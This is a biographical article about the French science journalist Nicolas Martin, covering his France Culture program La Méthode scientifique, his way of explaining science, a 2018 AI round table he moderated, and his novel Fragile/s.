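# Nicolas Martin, French science journalist and host of La Méthode scientifique

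## Career at Radio France and the record of La Méthode scientifique

Nicolas Martin (born 1976) is a French science journalist and novelist. From 2016 to 2022 he hosted *La Méthode scientifique* ("The Scientific Method"), an hour-long science program that aired every weekday afternoon on the public radio station France Culture. In December 2024 he met science students in Montpellier for a lecture and a writing workshop. *In Nicolas Martin's laboratory* (Montpellier Faculty of Sciences, 2024) introduced him as the program's former host and the author of a first science fiction novel, *Fragile/s* (2024).

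Martin's career before 2016 is much harder to document. France Culture's yearly press kits include short biographies, but mostly of people starting something new. The 2019–20 kit, for example, lists the degrees of the historian Xavier Mauduit, who was taking over the morning history hour. Martin already had a regular place in the schedule by then, and the kits for that season and the next two don't mention his training or any post he held before the program.

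### France Culture and the work of a producer

France Culture belongs to Radio France, the French public radio company, which also runs the general station France Inter and the news station franceinfo. It presents itself as the station of ideas, knowledge and the arts, and much of its weekday schedule is divided by subject. In 2019–20 the day began at 5 a.m. with lectures from the Collège de France, a public research and teaching institution in Paris. After the breakfast news, the station broadcast an hour of history at 9, philosophy at 10 and world affairs at 11, then economics at 2 p.m., literature and the arts at 3, science at 4 and a documentary at 5.

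Martin's program gave science an hour a day on France Culture, five hours a week, the same as history or philosophy. In 2002, the station had replaced its two science programs with a single weekly one on Thursday mornings, according to *La science sur la bonne longueur d'onde* (Droniou, 2002).

Press kits and journalists usually call Martin a *producteur*, for which the English word "producer" is a little misleading. A producer at France Culture devises a program and usually also presents it, while other people direct the sound or coordinate a series with many contributors. France Culture's summer 2022 press kit, *Et maintenant c'est l'été*, for instance, credits the producer Maylis Besserie as the author of a documentary on Elizabeth II and Marie Plaçais as its director.

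Martin both produced and presented *La Méthode scientifique*, so he shaped the program as well as hosting it, which not every radio presenter does. Bocquet (2022), in *La culture scientifique, un enjeu pour tous*, called him its "producteur et animateur" (producer and presenter). The Société Mathématique de France (2022), the French mathematical society, called him "producer" in its report on a round table about the media in the pandemic, where he spoke alongside three other journalists.

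The credits of *La Méthode scientifique* show that Martin did not make it alone. Leroy (2022), in *Produire des documentaires de création à France Culture*, questioned producers, directors and a coordinator at the station because it was hard to identify a single author behind its documentaries. The book's subtitle refers to "the necessity of collaboration". A daily studio program differs from an authored documentary, but collaboration seems to be necessary there too.

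### The program and its team

In all three season kits from 2019 to 2021, the program runs from 4 to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, just before the documentary series *LSD* (*La Série Documentaire*).

In *L'astrophysicien américain Neil deGrasse Tyson invité de Nicola Martin* (2021), France Culture described La Méthode scientifique as a daily hour about "the sciences, all the sciences" and the ethical, political, economic and social questions that come up in current research. Bocquet's examples of its subjects are precision medicine, gravitation and antimatter, and the history of violence, the last of which suggests that "all the sciences" included the human sciences.

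The hour-long program included a five-minute science news bulletin by Natacha Triou. France Culture announced it in 2019, along with daily bulletins for its history, philosophy and economics programs, which people could hear on air and read on the website. Triou's bulletin closed the program at 4:55 p.m. in 2019–20, opened it at 4:02 p.m. the next season, and returned to 4:55 p.m. in the last one. For 2021–22, France Culture replaced the other three bulletins with a feature in which specialists answered basic questions during the last five minutes of the weekday programs (France Culture, 2021). The science program kept its news bulletin on weekdays, and the science version of the new feature aired on Saturdays.

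Martin alternated as host with Antoine Beauchamp in 2021–22, when the schedule listed him "en alternance avec Antoine Beauchamp" without giving the split. Beauchamp was already involved in the program by May 2019, when the researcher Jérôme Sueur took part in an episode with a colleague, Thierry Aubin. Sueur (2019), in *France Culture Radio show*, credited the program to Beauchamp without mentioning Martin, but the station's schedule for the following season names only Martin as host. Attributing a particular episode therefore requires checking who presented it.

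Radio France also broadcast other science programs, including an hour with the philosopher of science Étienne Klein on France Culture, on Saturdays at 4 p.m., the same time as Martin's show. *Famille & Éducation*, the magazine that carried Bocquet's article, printed a listening list for parents in the same issue. Besides Martin's, the only program on the list that ran every weekday was Mathieu Vidard's *La Terre au carré*, at 2 p.m. on France Inter. Bocquet added that most French television had given up on popularizing science years before. Martin's show was therefore one of very few daily broadcasts in the country on which a researcher could talk at length.

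Alongside his 4 p.m. program, Martin worked on *Les Idées claires* ("Clear Ideas"), a series that France Culture made with franceinfo. The station explained the purpose of the series by saying that truth travels more slowly than lies. In its 2020–21 press kit, France Culture (2020) described it as a weekly item in which Martin debunked one common belief from any field of science. It came out as a video on Facebook and as a podcast, and Baptiste Muckensturm coordinated the videos.

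Martin could attract guests as prominent as the American astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who was due on the program on February 4, 2021. Tyson directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York and presented the television series *Cosmos*. France Culture introduced him as the heir of Carl Sagan, the astronomer who did much to bring the subject to American television. The interview was prompted by Tyson's book *Un astrophysicien dans votre salon* ("An Astrophysicist in Your Living Room"), which collects his correspondence with readers around the world, some of it about the cosmos and some quite personal. France Culture issued a separate press release for the interview the day before, so it evidently expected Tyson to bring in listeners.

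By then, Martin was something of a public figure in French radio. He took part in a session on science and journalism at Longueur d'ondes, a festival of radio and listening. Oufipo's *Procès-Verbal de Nicolas Martin*, a four-minute recording from the festival, describes him as the presenter nobody can stump.

### The audience in early 2022

*La Méthode scientifique* drew a record audience in its last months. The survey firm Médiamétrie estimated that 233,000 people aged 13 and over listened to it on an average weekday from January to March 2022, 79,000 more than a year earlier (France Culture, 2022). *LSD* and the evening debate program *Le Temps du débat* also set records.

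The release gives the new totals and the gains. The 2021 figures and the growth rates below follow from them.

| | Jan–Mar 2021 | Jan–Mar 2022 | Gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *La Méthode scientifique* (4 p.m.) | 154,000 | 233,000 | 79,000 | 51% |
| *LSD* (5 p.m.) | 186,000 | 301,000 | 115,000 | 62% |
| *Le Temps du débat* (6–7 p.m., with the news) | 267,000 | 326,000 | 59,000 | 22% |
| *Les Matins* (7 a.m.) | 668,000 | 714,000 | 46,000 | 7% |
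| Whole station | 1,576,000 | 1,786,000 | 210,000 | 13% |

The program thus grew almost four times as fast as the station. Put another way, about one in ten of France Culture's daily listeners heard it in early 2021, and about one in eight a year later. The starting point does not look like an unusually bad quarter, at least for the station: its 1,576,000 listeners in early 2021 are very close to its average of 1,583,000 for the whole 2020–21 season. (Whether the program itself was having a weak quarter is harder to tell, since the season kits give audience totals only for the station.)

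Bocquet's article credits Radio France's science programs with "several thousand" listeners, but by these numbers, one of them had well over 200,000 a day in the months around the magazine's publication.

It is unclear how much of the growth was due to Martin and his colleagues. France Culture attributed the results partly to a period of very heavy news. In her introduction to the summer schedule, the station's director, Sandrine Treiner, named the main stories as Covid, the outbreak of war in Ukraine and the French elections. The station's longer record fits that explanation. It gained 91,000 daily listeners in the 2019–20 season and only 20,000 in the next, then 210,000 in the year to early 2022. People who tuned in for the news may well have stayed for the science programs.

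Every program between 2 and 10 p.m. also gained listeners, and the three that broke records aired almost back to back from 4 to 7 p.m. The documentary after the science program grew even faster than the science program did, so something about late-afternoon listening probably helped all three. The release has no figures for other stations at the same hour, which would help to settle this.

The gains also overlap. Those of the four programs in the table add up to 299,000, more than the station's 210,000. Médiamétrie counts a person once for the station and once for each program they hear, so part of the growth must come from people who listened to several programs. Some of the 79,000 may have been longtime France Culture listeners who had started to tune in earlier or stay on longer.

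The station cited Médiamétrie's *126 000 Radio* survey up to June 2021 and its *EAR National* survey in 2022. The release does not state whether anything besides the name changed, and a change of method could affect a comparison between the two years. It also credits the program to Martin alone, although Beauchamp was alternating with him that season.

On-demand listening is the larger gap in the record, and the missing data probably makes the program's audience look smaller than it was. France Culture reported more than 43 million on-demand plays in March 2022 and 391,000 people a day listening after broadcast, but only for the station as a whole. An episode on gravitation stays relevant far longer than a news debate, so a science program might be expected to do well on demand. The 233,000 figure comes from the radio survey, which the station reports separately from its podcast figures,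 and also excludes the videos of *Les Idées claires*.

### The end of the program and its successor

*La Méthode scientifique* ended a few months after its audience record. The station switched to its summer schedule on July 4, 2022, and the program did not return in the autumn. In its April release, France Culture had presented the program as one of the season's successes and did not mention any plan to end it. A shrinking audience is unlikely to have been the reason.

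The station kept the weekday science hour, now called *La Science, CQFD* and presented by Natacha Triou, who had read the science news on Martin's program since at least 2019. The letters stand for *ce qu'il fallait démontrer*, the French counterpart of the "QED" at the end of a proof, so the new title, like the old one, refers to how scientists establish a result. By the following spring, researchers were announcing their appearances on the program, much as Sueur had done with its predecessor. IMCBio's *Broadcast of an issue of the programme CQFD dedicated to PFAS* (2023), a notice from the University of Strasbourg, announced an episode on May 3, 2023 about PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals.

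## How Martin explained science, on air and in interviews

In the spring of 2022, Martin told *Famille & Éducation* how he tried to hold the attention of listeners with different levels of knowledge. The magazine reported that he used a "funnel", starting with the broadest information and working down to the most precise. He said presenters should not be afraid to take on complex subjects or to let listeners miss some of the subtleties, a slightly more modest claim than the magazine's headline that no subject is out of reach.

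That is the full description, and it includes no example. An episode from more than three years earlier gives some idea of whether he worked that way.

### The funnel in one episode

In November 2018, Martin devoted an hour to open source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. April, a French association that promotes free software, published a transcript, *Open Source* (2018), which it lightly edited for readability. April prefers the term "free software" to "open source", and so takes a side in a dispute over terms that the episode covered.

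The guests were Stéfane Fermigier, who ran a software company and co-chaired a national council of free software businesses, and Alexandre Hocquet, a historian of science at the University of Lorraine.

Martin opened by telling listeners that Microsoft had bought GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for $7.5 billion in June, and that IBM had bought the software company Red Hat for $34 billion in October. He called GitHub and Red Hat giants of open source, defined the movement in one sentence, and described free software as its underlying philosophy. He then asked whether computing had converted to a libertarian ideology, and immediately answered that it was far from doing so. This gave listeners who had never heard of either company a rough definition of open source and a reason to care about it.

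Martin then introduced an analogy by playing a clip from a 2002 documentary about Linux, the best-known free operating system. In it, the programmer Richard Stallman compares software to cooking. A program, like a recipe, is a list of steps for producing a result. Cooks share recipes with friends and change them. Stallman asks the viewer to imagine a world where changing a recipe is forbidden and sharing one can lead to years in prison. Hocquet then contrasted Soylent, a meal substitute whose recipe anyone can modify, with Coca-Cola. Martin called Coca-Cola's recipe "proprietary", so listeners heard the technical term applied to a soft drink before anyone applied it to code.

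He then turned to the early internet, when companies such as AOL tried to build closed platforms, and asked whether free software's best years were over. Hocquet largely thought so, because free software had spread with the help of the personal computer, a standard machine made of interchangeable parts, and phones had since displaced it. Fermigier disagreed and pointed to all the start-ups that depend on free tools. They had this debate before anyone had properly explained what the free software movement was.

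At 4:10 p.m. Martin named the subject and the guests again. He warned listeners that free software and open source were not quite the same thing, and asked Hocquet to explain the difference.

Hocquet gave a roundabout answer. He traced the word "open" to the philosopher Karl Popper, whose book *The Open Society and Its Enemies* defended Western democracy, and then to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He then drew a political distinction, saying that advocates of "open" software want transparency because it is efficient, while advocates of "free" software are resisting private ownership of code. In the transcript, he also says that for Popper, whatever is refutable falls outside science. Popper held the opposite. Hocquet, or April, probably dropped the prefix from "irrefutable", but Martin didn't correct the sentence, and a newcomer would not have known how to.

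Martin tried to sum up the distinction with a formula he said people often use, that free software is the philosophy and open source the method. Fermigier partly agreed and offered a more practical history. He said Stallman coined "free software" in 1983 or 1984, but the English word "free" also means "at no cost", which made it hard to sell anything under that name, so in 1998 people close to business came up with "open source". In practice, Fermigier said, the two labels cover the same programs. He had seen the two meanings of "free" confused that morning in a headline about a "free" Photoshop clone, which cost nothing but was not free software.

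By this point the conversation had narrowed to licenses, the legal terms on which people may reuse a work. Hocquet proposed a test based on one clause, Share Alike, which obliges anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. Martin stopped him to ask for a definition, for people not "completely bilingual" in the language of computing, and added the example of a photograph that its owner puts online and agrees to let others share. When the discussion moved on, he came back to ask what Share Alike changes in practice. Fermigier objected that Hocquet had picked licenses designed for artistic works, and explained that software licenses have an equivalent split. "Copyleft" licenses require people to pass on their modifications in certain circumstances, while "permissive" ones come from a different ideology and suit different businesses.

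Martin followed the funnel here, starting with two takeovers in the news and ending at a single clause in a license. His progress was uneven, mostly because the guests kept widening the subject again. He explained mostly in short interruptions, translating "freeware", "branding" and "fashionable" into French and giving the full name behind an abbreviation. He was quicker to translate an English word than to explain an idea, and he left Fermigier's remarks on interoperability and web standards unexplained. One transcript is not enough to tell how typical the hour was.

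### Whether newcomers could keep up

Martin's approach could lose some listeners. Before the guests in the open source episode reached licenses, a newcomer had already heard two specialists disagree about whether the central distinction mattered. A presenter addressing the general public also could not assume much scientific knowledge. Bocquet's article cites a long-running French survey in which people answer more or less elementary science questions. On average, they got two out of three right in the 1990s and slightly more than half in 2020.

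Martin's reply was that one must trust listeners' intelligence.

This works well for the narrow end of the funnel, since a person who never understood Share Alike could still come away with the recipe analogy and the news that two companies had spent $41.5 billion on open source. It works less well for someone who misses the beginning, because everything later depends on it. A very intelligent listener may also not know what a software license is. Martin seems to have understood this in the studio, where he was more careful than his slogan suggests and interrupted a historian to get the term defined.

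He also reminded listeners that they could replay the program online or as a podcast, which makes losing track less of a problem. The program's audience was growing when he gave the interview, so its difficulty evidently did not drive many people away. However, audience surveys don't measure how much listeners understood.

### Explaining science during the pandemic

Covid made the method much harder to apply. A presenter can begin broadly only if researchers more or less agree on the general picture, and in early 2020 there was little such agreement.

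On January 25, 2022, at a day of talks on "telling science in a time of crisis", Martin talked about how he explained science. Six learned societies, including the French computing and mathematical societies, organized the event with the association of science journalists and the national library. *Raconter la science en temps de crise* (Michaut, 2022), a science journalist's account of the day, records what he said on the media panel. The computing society's bulletin, *1024*, later ran the same text under the title *Journée « Raconter la science en temps de crise »* (2022).

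The moderator, Yves Sciama, asked the four panelists what had been hardest and what they had learned. Martin, who had presented a daily column on the epidemic, said he had been too absorbed in the daily work to see where the steady stream of studies was heading. He and his colleagues therefore went through the studies day by day and showed how the research was changing. He said they had tried to distinguish science from research, by which he meant science still in the making. Research sometimes contradicts itself, which he thought had confused the public, and he thought certain public figures and media outlets had added to the confusion.

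For the first time in his career, Martin had specialists check his scripts before broadcast, because he didn't want to leave in a single error. He also chose to answer listeners' emails, except the insulting ones, and said he had suffered burnout.

These precautions fit awkwardly with the relaxed attitude to detail that he described to *Famille & Éducation* at about the same time. Listeners can miss a subtlety about antimatter without harm, but in a study of a possible Covid treatment, the subtlety may be that the study is too weak to act on, which is then the main point to explain.

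The other panelists had faced different problems. Mathilde Fontez edited the monthly *Epsiloon*, which ran overviews because its three-week publication delay kept it from following events. Hervé Morin of *Le Monde* recalled that 500 scientific papers went online in the last week of April 2020. He had learned that good journalism can rest on preprints, papers that other researchers have not yet reviewed, and that articles in leading journals sometimes deserve suspicion. Céline Pigalle, of the news channel BFMTV, had one health specialist when the crisis began and now had a department of ten. She had found that facts do not persuade part of the population.

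Martin clashed with Pigalle over Didier Raoult, the infectious disease specialist who promoted the antimalarial drug hydroxychloroquine as a Covid treatment. Pigalle defended her channel's coverage, saying that people had at first considered Raoult serious and that he had then become impossible to ignore. Martin asked why the channel had not confronted Raoult with a science journalist or an expert. He later said that researchers like Raoult and the virologist Luc Montagnier do "colossal harm" to scientific information, and that journalists who show how weak their claims are receive many insults.

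The figures on the hydroxychloroquine affair in Michaut's account come from another speaker, Antoine Bayet, editorial director of a review that studies the media. Bayet said that broadcasters had mentioned the drug up to 35 times an hour. A Facebook group devoted to Raoult gained 400,000 members within weeks, and in the last full week of March 2020 it generated 1.8 million shares, compared with 1.7 million for six large news outlets combined. Bayet attributed Raoult's success mainly to a very effective communication strategy. Martin's complaint was more narrowly about how journalists had handled an interviewee.

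Bruno David, president of the national natural history museum, drew the same distinction between science and research at the same event, but he called the pandemic a missed opportunity to show the public how science advances. Étienne Klein, Martin's colleague at France Culture, made a similar point in Bocquet's article, saying the media could have explained double-blind trials and the placebo effect as events unfolded. By his own account, Martin had been trying to do something like this every day, but one program could have only a limited effect on the general impression people got.

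Trusting the audience did not solve another problem, which was that many members of the public were not inclined to trust journalists like Martin. The sociologist Michel Dubois, one of the researchers behind the survey that Bocquet cites, told the meeting that on the coronavirus the public trusted doctors and academics but not journalists. People did not distinguish science journalists from other journalists.

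### A round table on artificial intelligence

The sources consulted include no episode of *La Méthode scientifique* about AI. They do include a public round table that Martin moderated at the Sorbonne in March 2018, two days after the French president had set out his plans for AI. The transcript, April's *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?* (2018), runs to more than an hour of discussion. (The title means "When will an artificial intelligence win a Nobel?")

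Martin's guests were Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist who works on emotion in speech; Jean Ponce, a professor at the École normale supérieure; and Benjamin Bayart, co-founder of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net.

Martin framed artificial intelligence as a choice between a Nobel Prize and a dunce's cap. He first read out the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end humanity, and named others who had voiced similar fears, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates. He contrasted these warnings with the computer scientist Gérard Berry's joke that computers are dangerous because they are completely stupid, then moved to more specific questions.

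| Martin's question | The guests' answers |
|---|---|
| Is "intelligence" the right word? | Devillers: it encourages fantasies. Ponce: machines lack common sense, but an important field needs a name. Bayart: it is a misnomer for computers doing statistics. |
| Do people pass their biases on to machines? | Ponce: results always reflect the training data, and responsibility lies with people. Bayart: data that represent humanity faithfully will be sexist and racist. |
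| Does a huge quantity of data cancel the bias out? | Devillers: no, a large collection need not be representative. |
| Could a machine ever know what a dog is, beyond the label? | Ponce: gradually, through research as well as computing power. Bayart: not until someone can model intelligence mathematically. |
| What is likely in the medium term? | Ponce: learning with few or no labels added by hand, a goal for the next ten years. |

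As in the open source episode, Martin stopped to have a term defined for the audience, this time "singularity". Ponce described it as the day machines become as intelligent as people, and saw no sign that it was closer than it had been twenty years earlier. Martin also used concrete cases to introduce his questions. He asked about bias using the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist messages within a day of its launch on Twitter. He asked about justice using a famous unsolved French murder case that investigators had reopened after software found links in the file.

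The sharpest disagreement was over work. Bayart described a warehouse where a computer plans the route and a person follows it, carrying the crates, and asked whether automation frees people or subjugates them. Devillers called this a caricature. Ponce explained that engineers had been trying since the 1960s to get robots to load pallets, and that people still did the lifting because machines have difficulty grasping objects.

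Martin started broadly and narrowed the discussion, as the funnel requires, then turned to speculation toward the end. He asked the panel to suppose that strong AI, a machine with general intelligence, already existed. He asked whether it would need a body, and whether such machines would become a new working class, laboring without reward. Devillers was dismayed to find science fiction in a scientific discussion. Martin replied that he was only extending the question, and asked whether it was illegitimate to raise it.

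The panel was discussing the systems of 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and some of its judgments are now out of date. Devillers gave irony as an example of something machines cannot understand, but current language models often recognize it. Ponce's hope for learning without hand-made labels has held up better, since those models learn largely from unlabeled text.

The sources consulted contain no opinion on AI that Martin clearly gave as his own. When he said that evening that strong AI would not arrive tomorrow, and probably not the day after, he presented this as something "we" had now understood, to sum up his guests before the next question. He also said that no machine can model emotions, but offered this as a continuation of what Devillers had just said.

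## The novel Fragile/s and other work since 2022

Martin published his first novel, *Fragile/s*, with Au diable vauvert in 2024, two years after his program ended. It is science fiction, a genre he had brought up in a scientific discussion in 2018, when Laurence Devillers objected to its inclusion. The book runs to 427 pages and ends with a bibliography, which is unusual for a novel and suggests that he read up on its subject.

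### Typhaine and her son

The novel is set in a near-future France where fertility is collapsing and most newborns have fragile X syndrome, a genetic disorder. The state is testing a fertilization program, the *Programme expérimental de génoembryologie*, and Typhaine gets a place because of her husband's position. The narrator, one of the 1,500 women in this first group, calls them the nation's "mères pondeuses" (laying mothers, as in laying hens).

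Typhaine gives birth to a healthy boy, Nolan. He develops so fast that she starts to wonder whether the thing she carried for nine months is really her son, according to Les Mille Mondes' review *Fragile/s, un roman viscéral* (2026). The program's doctors have kept their promise, yet the healthy child is the frightening one. Meanwhile, the authorities tighten their control over the mothers, and the country slides into dictatorship.

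Martin tells part of this through documents. There are transcripts of an audio diary, Typhaine's own writings and government papers, and the typography changes from one to the next. (An audio diary is a fairly natural device for someone who had spent years in radio.)

### Fragile X, the Y chromosome and where the novel departs from them

Fragile X syndrome is the most common inherited cause of intellectual disability. It involves *FMR1*, a gene on the X chromosome that brain cells need to form and adjust their connections. Near the start of the gene, a sequence of three DNA letters repeats about 30 times in most people. The number of repeats can grow from one generation to the next. Above roughly 200, the cell shuts the gene down and stops making its protein. The syndrome is named for the tip of the affected chromosome, which can look under a microscope as if it is about to break off.

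Boys usually have the more severe form because they have only one X chromosome. Girls have two, and the healthy copy makes up for some of the loss.

The novel exaggerates how common the syndrome is. It actually affects about one boy in 4,000 to 7,000, and fewer girls. Ordinary inheritance could not easily raise the rate above half of all births. The jump to more than 200 repeats happens almost entirely when a mother passes on the gene, and a woman with one long copy and one normal copy passes the long one to about half of her children. So even if every mother in France were such a carrier, at most about half of the babies would have the syndrome. The rate in the novel would require many women with two long copies, or some new cause that lengthens healthy genes.

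The second departure is that the novel's syndrome, as Les Mille Mondes describes it, causes sterility as well as cognitive delay. Real fragile X does not normally make people sterile. Its link with infertility is mostly in female carriers, who have between 55 and 200 repeats and don't have the syndrome themselves. About one in five of them stops ovulating normally before the age of 40. Martin seems to have merged the two conditions, which helps the plot because a single diagnosis now threatens both the next generation's cognitive development and its ability to have children.

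The Montpellier Faculty of Sciences mentioned a second biological theme, the degeneration of the Y chromosome, which normally makes an embryo develop as male and carries genes for producing sperm. The X and Y began as an ordinary matching pair well over 100 million years ago. Matching chromosomes swap segments when the body makes eggs and sperm, which helps separate damaged genes from healthy ones. The Y stopped swapping with the X along most of its length, so damage built up, and it has lost nearly all the genes the two once shared.

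In the early 2000s, the geneticist Jennifer Graves estimated that at its average rate of gene loss the Y chromosome would be gone in about 10 million years. Others doubt that it is still shrinking. Geneticists who compared the human Y with the rhesus macaque's found that ours had lost only one of its old genes in the 25 million years since the two lineages separated. A few rodent species have lost the Y altogether and still produce males. Nobody expects gene loss from the human Y to lower birth rates within a human lifetime, so a near-future novel has to make it happen far faster.

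Nolan is the largest departure. Clinics can already help couples at risk of having a child with fragile X by testing embryos and implanting one without the long copy. A state program that did this on a large scale would be politically alarming but would not require much new biology, whereas making a child precocious would. Thousands of genetic variants influence cognitive ability, nearly all of them very slightly, and no known change to an embryo produces an infant who develops like Nolan.

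Fragile/s is fiction, so its inaccuracies are not mistakes on Martin's part. But it uses the real names of conditions, and a reader who first learned about fragile X from the novel would get the wrong idea of how common the condition is and how it affects fertility.

### Reception

Les Mille Mondes, a French site about speculative fiction, reviewed *Fragile/s* in September 2026, after Le Livre de Poche reissued it in paperback. The reviewer, who read a press copy, found the book visceral and very original. They thought its main strength was its characters, especially the women, who resist in different ways and end up broken but never defeated. They also praised its portrayal of parenthood as much less sugar-coated than in many novels.

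The reviewer's complaints were mostly about form. The reviewer found some of the typographical effects awkward or heavy, and said they left a few passages so unclear that it was impossible to tell whether the fault was an error, an inconsistency or clumsiness. That is a fairly serious problem in a book that asks readers to piece together a story from documents. The reviewer also found the ending a little abrupt, regretted that some questions go unanswered, and warned that the characters' physical and psychological suffering is sometimes hard to bear.

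About two-thirds of the way through, the story moves from political anticipation into outright science fiction. The reviewer expected the shift to divide readers but defended it because it shows how far a government will go to stay in power.

The reviewer also argued that the book is too close to current events to count as a dystopia, citing "demographic rearmament", a ban on abortion, the return of the death penalty, mass surveillance, eugenics and state racism. The first is topical, since President Emmanuel Macron had used the phrase in January 2024 when he announced measures to raise the birth rate. But the argument works less well for abortion and the death penalty. France wrote the freedom to have an abortion into its constitution in March 2024, and its constitution has prohibited the death penalty since 2007. "Dystopia" seems a reasonable word for a France that has reversed both, and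 the reviewer uses it again a few paragraphs later.

The public library in Vire, Normandy, catalogued Martin's book as a "roman d'anticipation politique" and shelved it for teenagers and adults.

*Fragile/s* was in the running for at least one prize, a regional award in the south of France. In November 2024 it was one of 22 novels on the second list, alongside general fiction from publishers such as Gallimard and Plon (Prix littéraire Région Sud, *Pré sélections 2025-2026*, 2024). It did not make the final ten (Prix littéraire Région Sud, *Pré sélections 2025-2026*, 2025), and it doesn't appear to have won any award. Still, it did reasonably well for a first novel, reaching a general literary list and getting a paperback edition within two years.

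### Martin's account of science fiction

On December 4, 2024, Martin visited science students in Montpellier for the Festi'sciences festival. He gave a lecture and led a workshop where about fifteen students tried writing a science fiction short story. He also gave an interview to the faculty's arts and science officer and three members of SCRIBES, the student writing association that co-organized the visit.

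He told the students that science fiction "as we understand it today" starts with *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley's novel of 1818. The British writer Brian Aldiss did much to popularize this common view in the 1970s. Its supporters argue that Victor Frankenstein makes his creature in a laboratory, after studying chemistry and anatomy, whereas earlier tales would have used magic or a god. Some historians start the genre much earlier, for instance with Johannes Kepler's *Somnium*, a 17th-century story about a voyage to the moon. Martin also said that science fiction has its roots in a much older tradition of speculative writing, and that it gained official recognition as a genre only in 1926, the year the first American magazine devoted to it appeared.

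He said that writing science fiction in 2024 means "starting from current reality and changing the parameters ...". He compared this to philosophy, where "you create a system and observe how it reacts".

*Fragile/s* shows what he had in mind. French births have been falling since about 2010, largely because people are having fewer children or having them later. Martin changes the cause, so that people can no longer have healthy children even if they want them. He also puts the far right in charge of France and much of Europe, then asks what such a government would do. It would probably treat pregnancy as a matter of national survival, choose mothers by their husbands' rank, and watch them closely afterward. Each step follows plausibly from the previous one, which may be why the reviewer found the book so realistic. The precocious child is another, much bigger change.

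The comparison with a thought experiment has limits, though. A philosopher who wants to know what matters in a case tries to change one thing and keep the rest the same. Martin changes at least two things at the start, so the novel can't show whether the infertility leads to the dictatorship or whether a far-right government would have created one anyway. "Observe" is also too strong a word, because Martin decides how the system reacts, and the only check on him is whether readers find the result believable. Philosophers have a milder version of this problem, since their thought experiments rely on intuitions that other people may not share. The method works well for making readers consider a possibility, but it is much weaker as evidence about what would really happen.

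Martin had used the same technique as a moderator at the Sorbonne, when he asked his guests to suppose that strong AI already existed and to consider the consequences. The guests supplied the answers and could reject the premise.

Martin's interest in fiction predates his interest in science. The Montpellier Faculty of Sciences reported that he had read and written imaginative fiction since he was very young, and that he said this first made him curious. He also told the students that there is a "close connection" between science and science fiction, and that anyone immersed in science naturally sees how literature draws on it. His novel therefore looks less like a late change of direction than it might to someone who knew him only from the radio.

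The students quoted the Renaissance writer François Rabelais's line that science without conscience is only the ruin of the soul, and asked Martin how to keep dystopia from becoming reality. Nearly two years later, the reviewer at Les Mille Mondes echoed the line in criticizing the novel's government for allowing "a science without conscience or safeguards".

### Les Utopiales

Much of Martin's other documented work since 2022 has been for Les Utopiales, an international science fiction festival in Nantes that has brought scientists and writers together since 2000 and draws tens of thousands of visitors a year. Its president is the astrophysicist Roland Lehoucq.

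Martin joined the committee that programs the debates and talks at Les Utopiales in 2024, the year his novel came out. The festival's *Programme 2024* (2024) introduced him as an author and journalist. He and the other members, the publisher Yann Olivier, the bookseller Eva Sinanian and the novelist Floriane Soulas, took over from the writer Jeanne-A Debats. All four were still on the committee in 2025, when the festival's theme was "singularities", according to Les Utopiales' *Programme* (2025).

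In 2025 he also chaired the jury of the festival's prize for a European novel or story collection. According to Les Utopiales' *Prix Utopiales* (2025), each publisher could propose two books, booksellers across France voted for their favorites, and the five with the most votes went to a jury of volunteer readers. The rules reserve the chair for a leading figure in the genre or a specialist in it, so the organizers evidently thought Martin qualified a year after his first novel. One of the five finalists, Christopher Bouix's *Le Mensonge suffit*, came from Martin's own publisher, but the booksellers had chosen the shortlist. Between the spring announcement and the festival, the prize money rose from €2,000 to €3,000 and the number of readers on the jury from four to five.

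He also spoke at the festival. Les Utopiales (2025) announced him, Debats and Ludovic Calandreau for a round table titled "La ruche, une individualité alien" ("The hive, an alien individuality"), on whether an individual can exist in a hive, among insects or among the aliens that writers model on them. The organizers wrote that genetics determines social roles in such species. That is too simple for honeybees, since a larva's diet largely decides whether it becomes a queen or a worker. The panel's question is close to the one in *Fragile/s*, where a state sets 1,500 women apart to breed for the nation.

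The festival kept him in touch with former colleagues. France Culture was its exclusive radio partner, and the 2025 participants included Étienne Klein and Natacha Triou, who had taken over the station's weekday science hour.

The 2025 documents describe Martin as an author, screenwriter, director and radio producer. They don't name a film or current radio program for the last three roles, and *réalisateur*, the French word for "director", can refer to radio as well as film.
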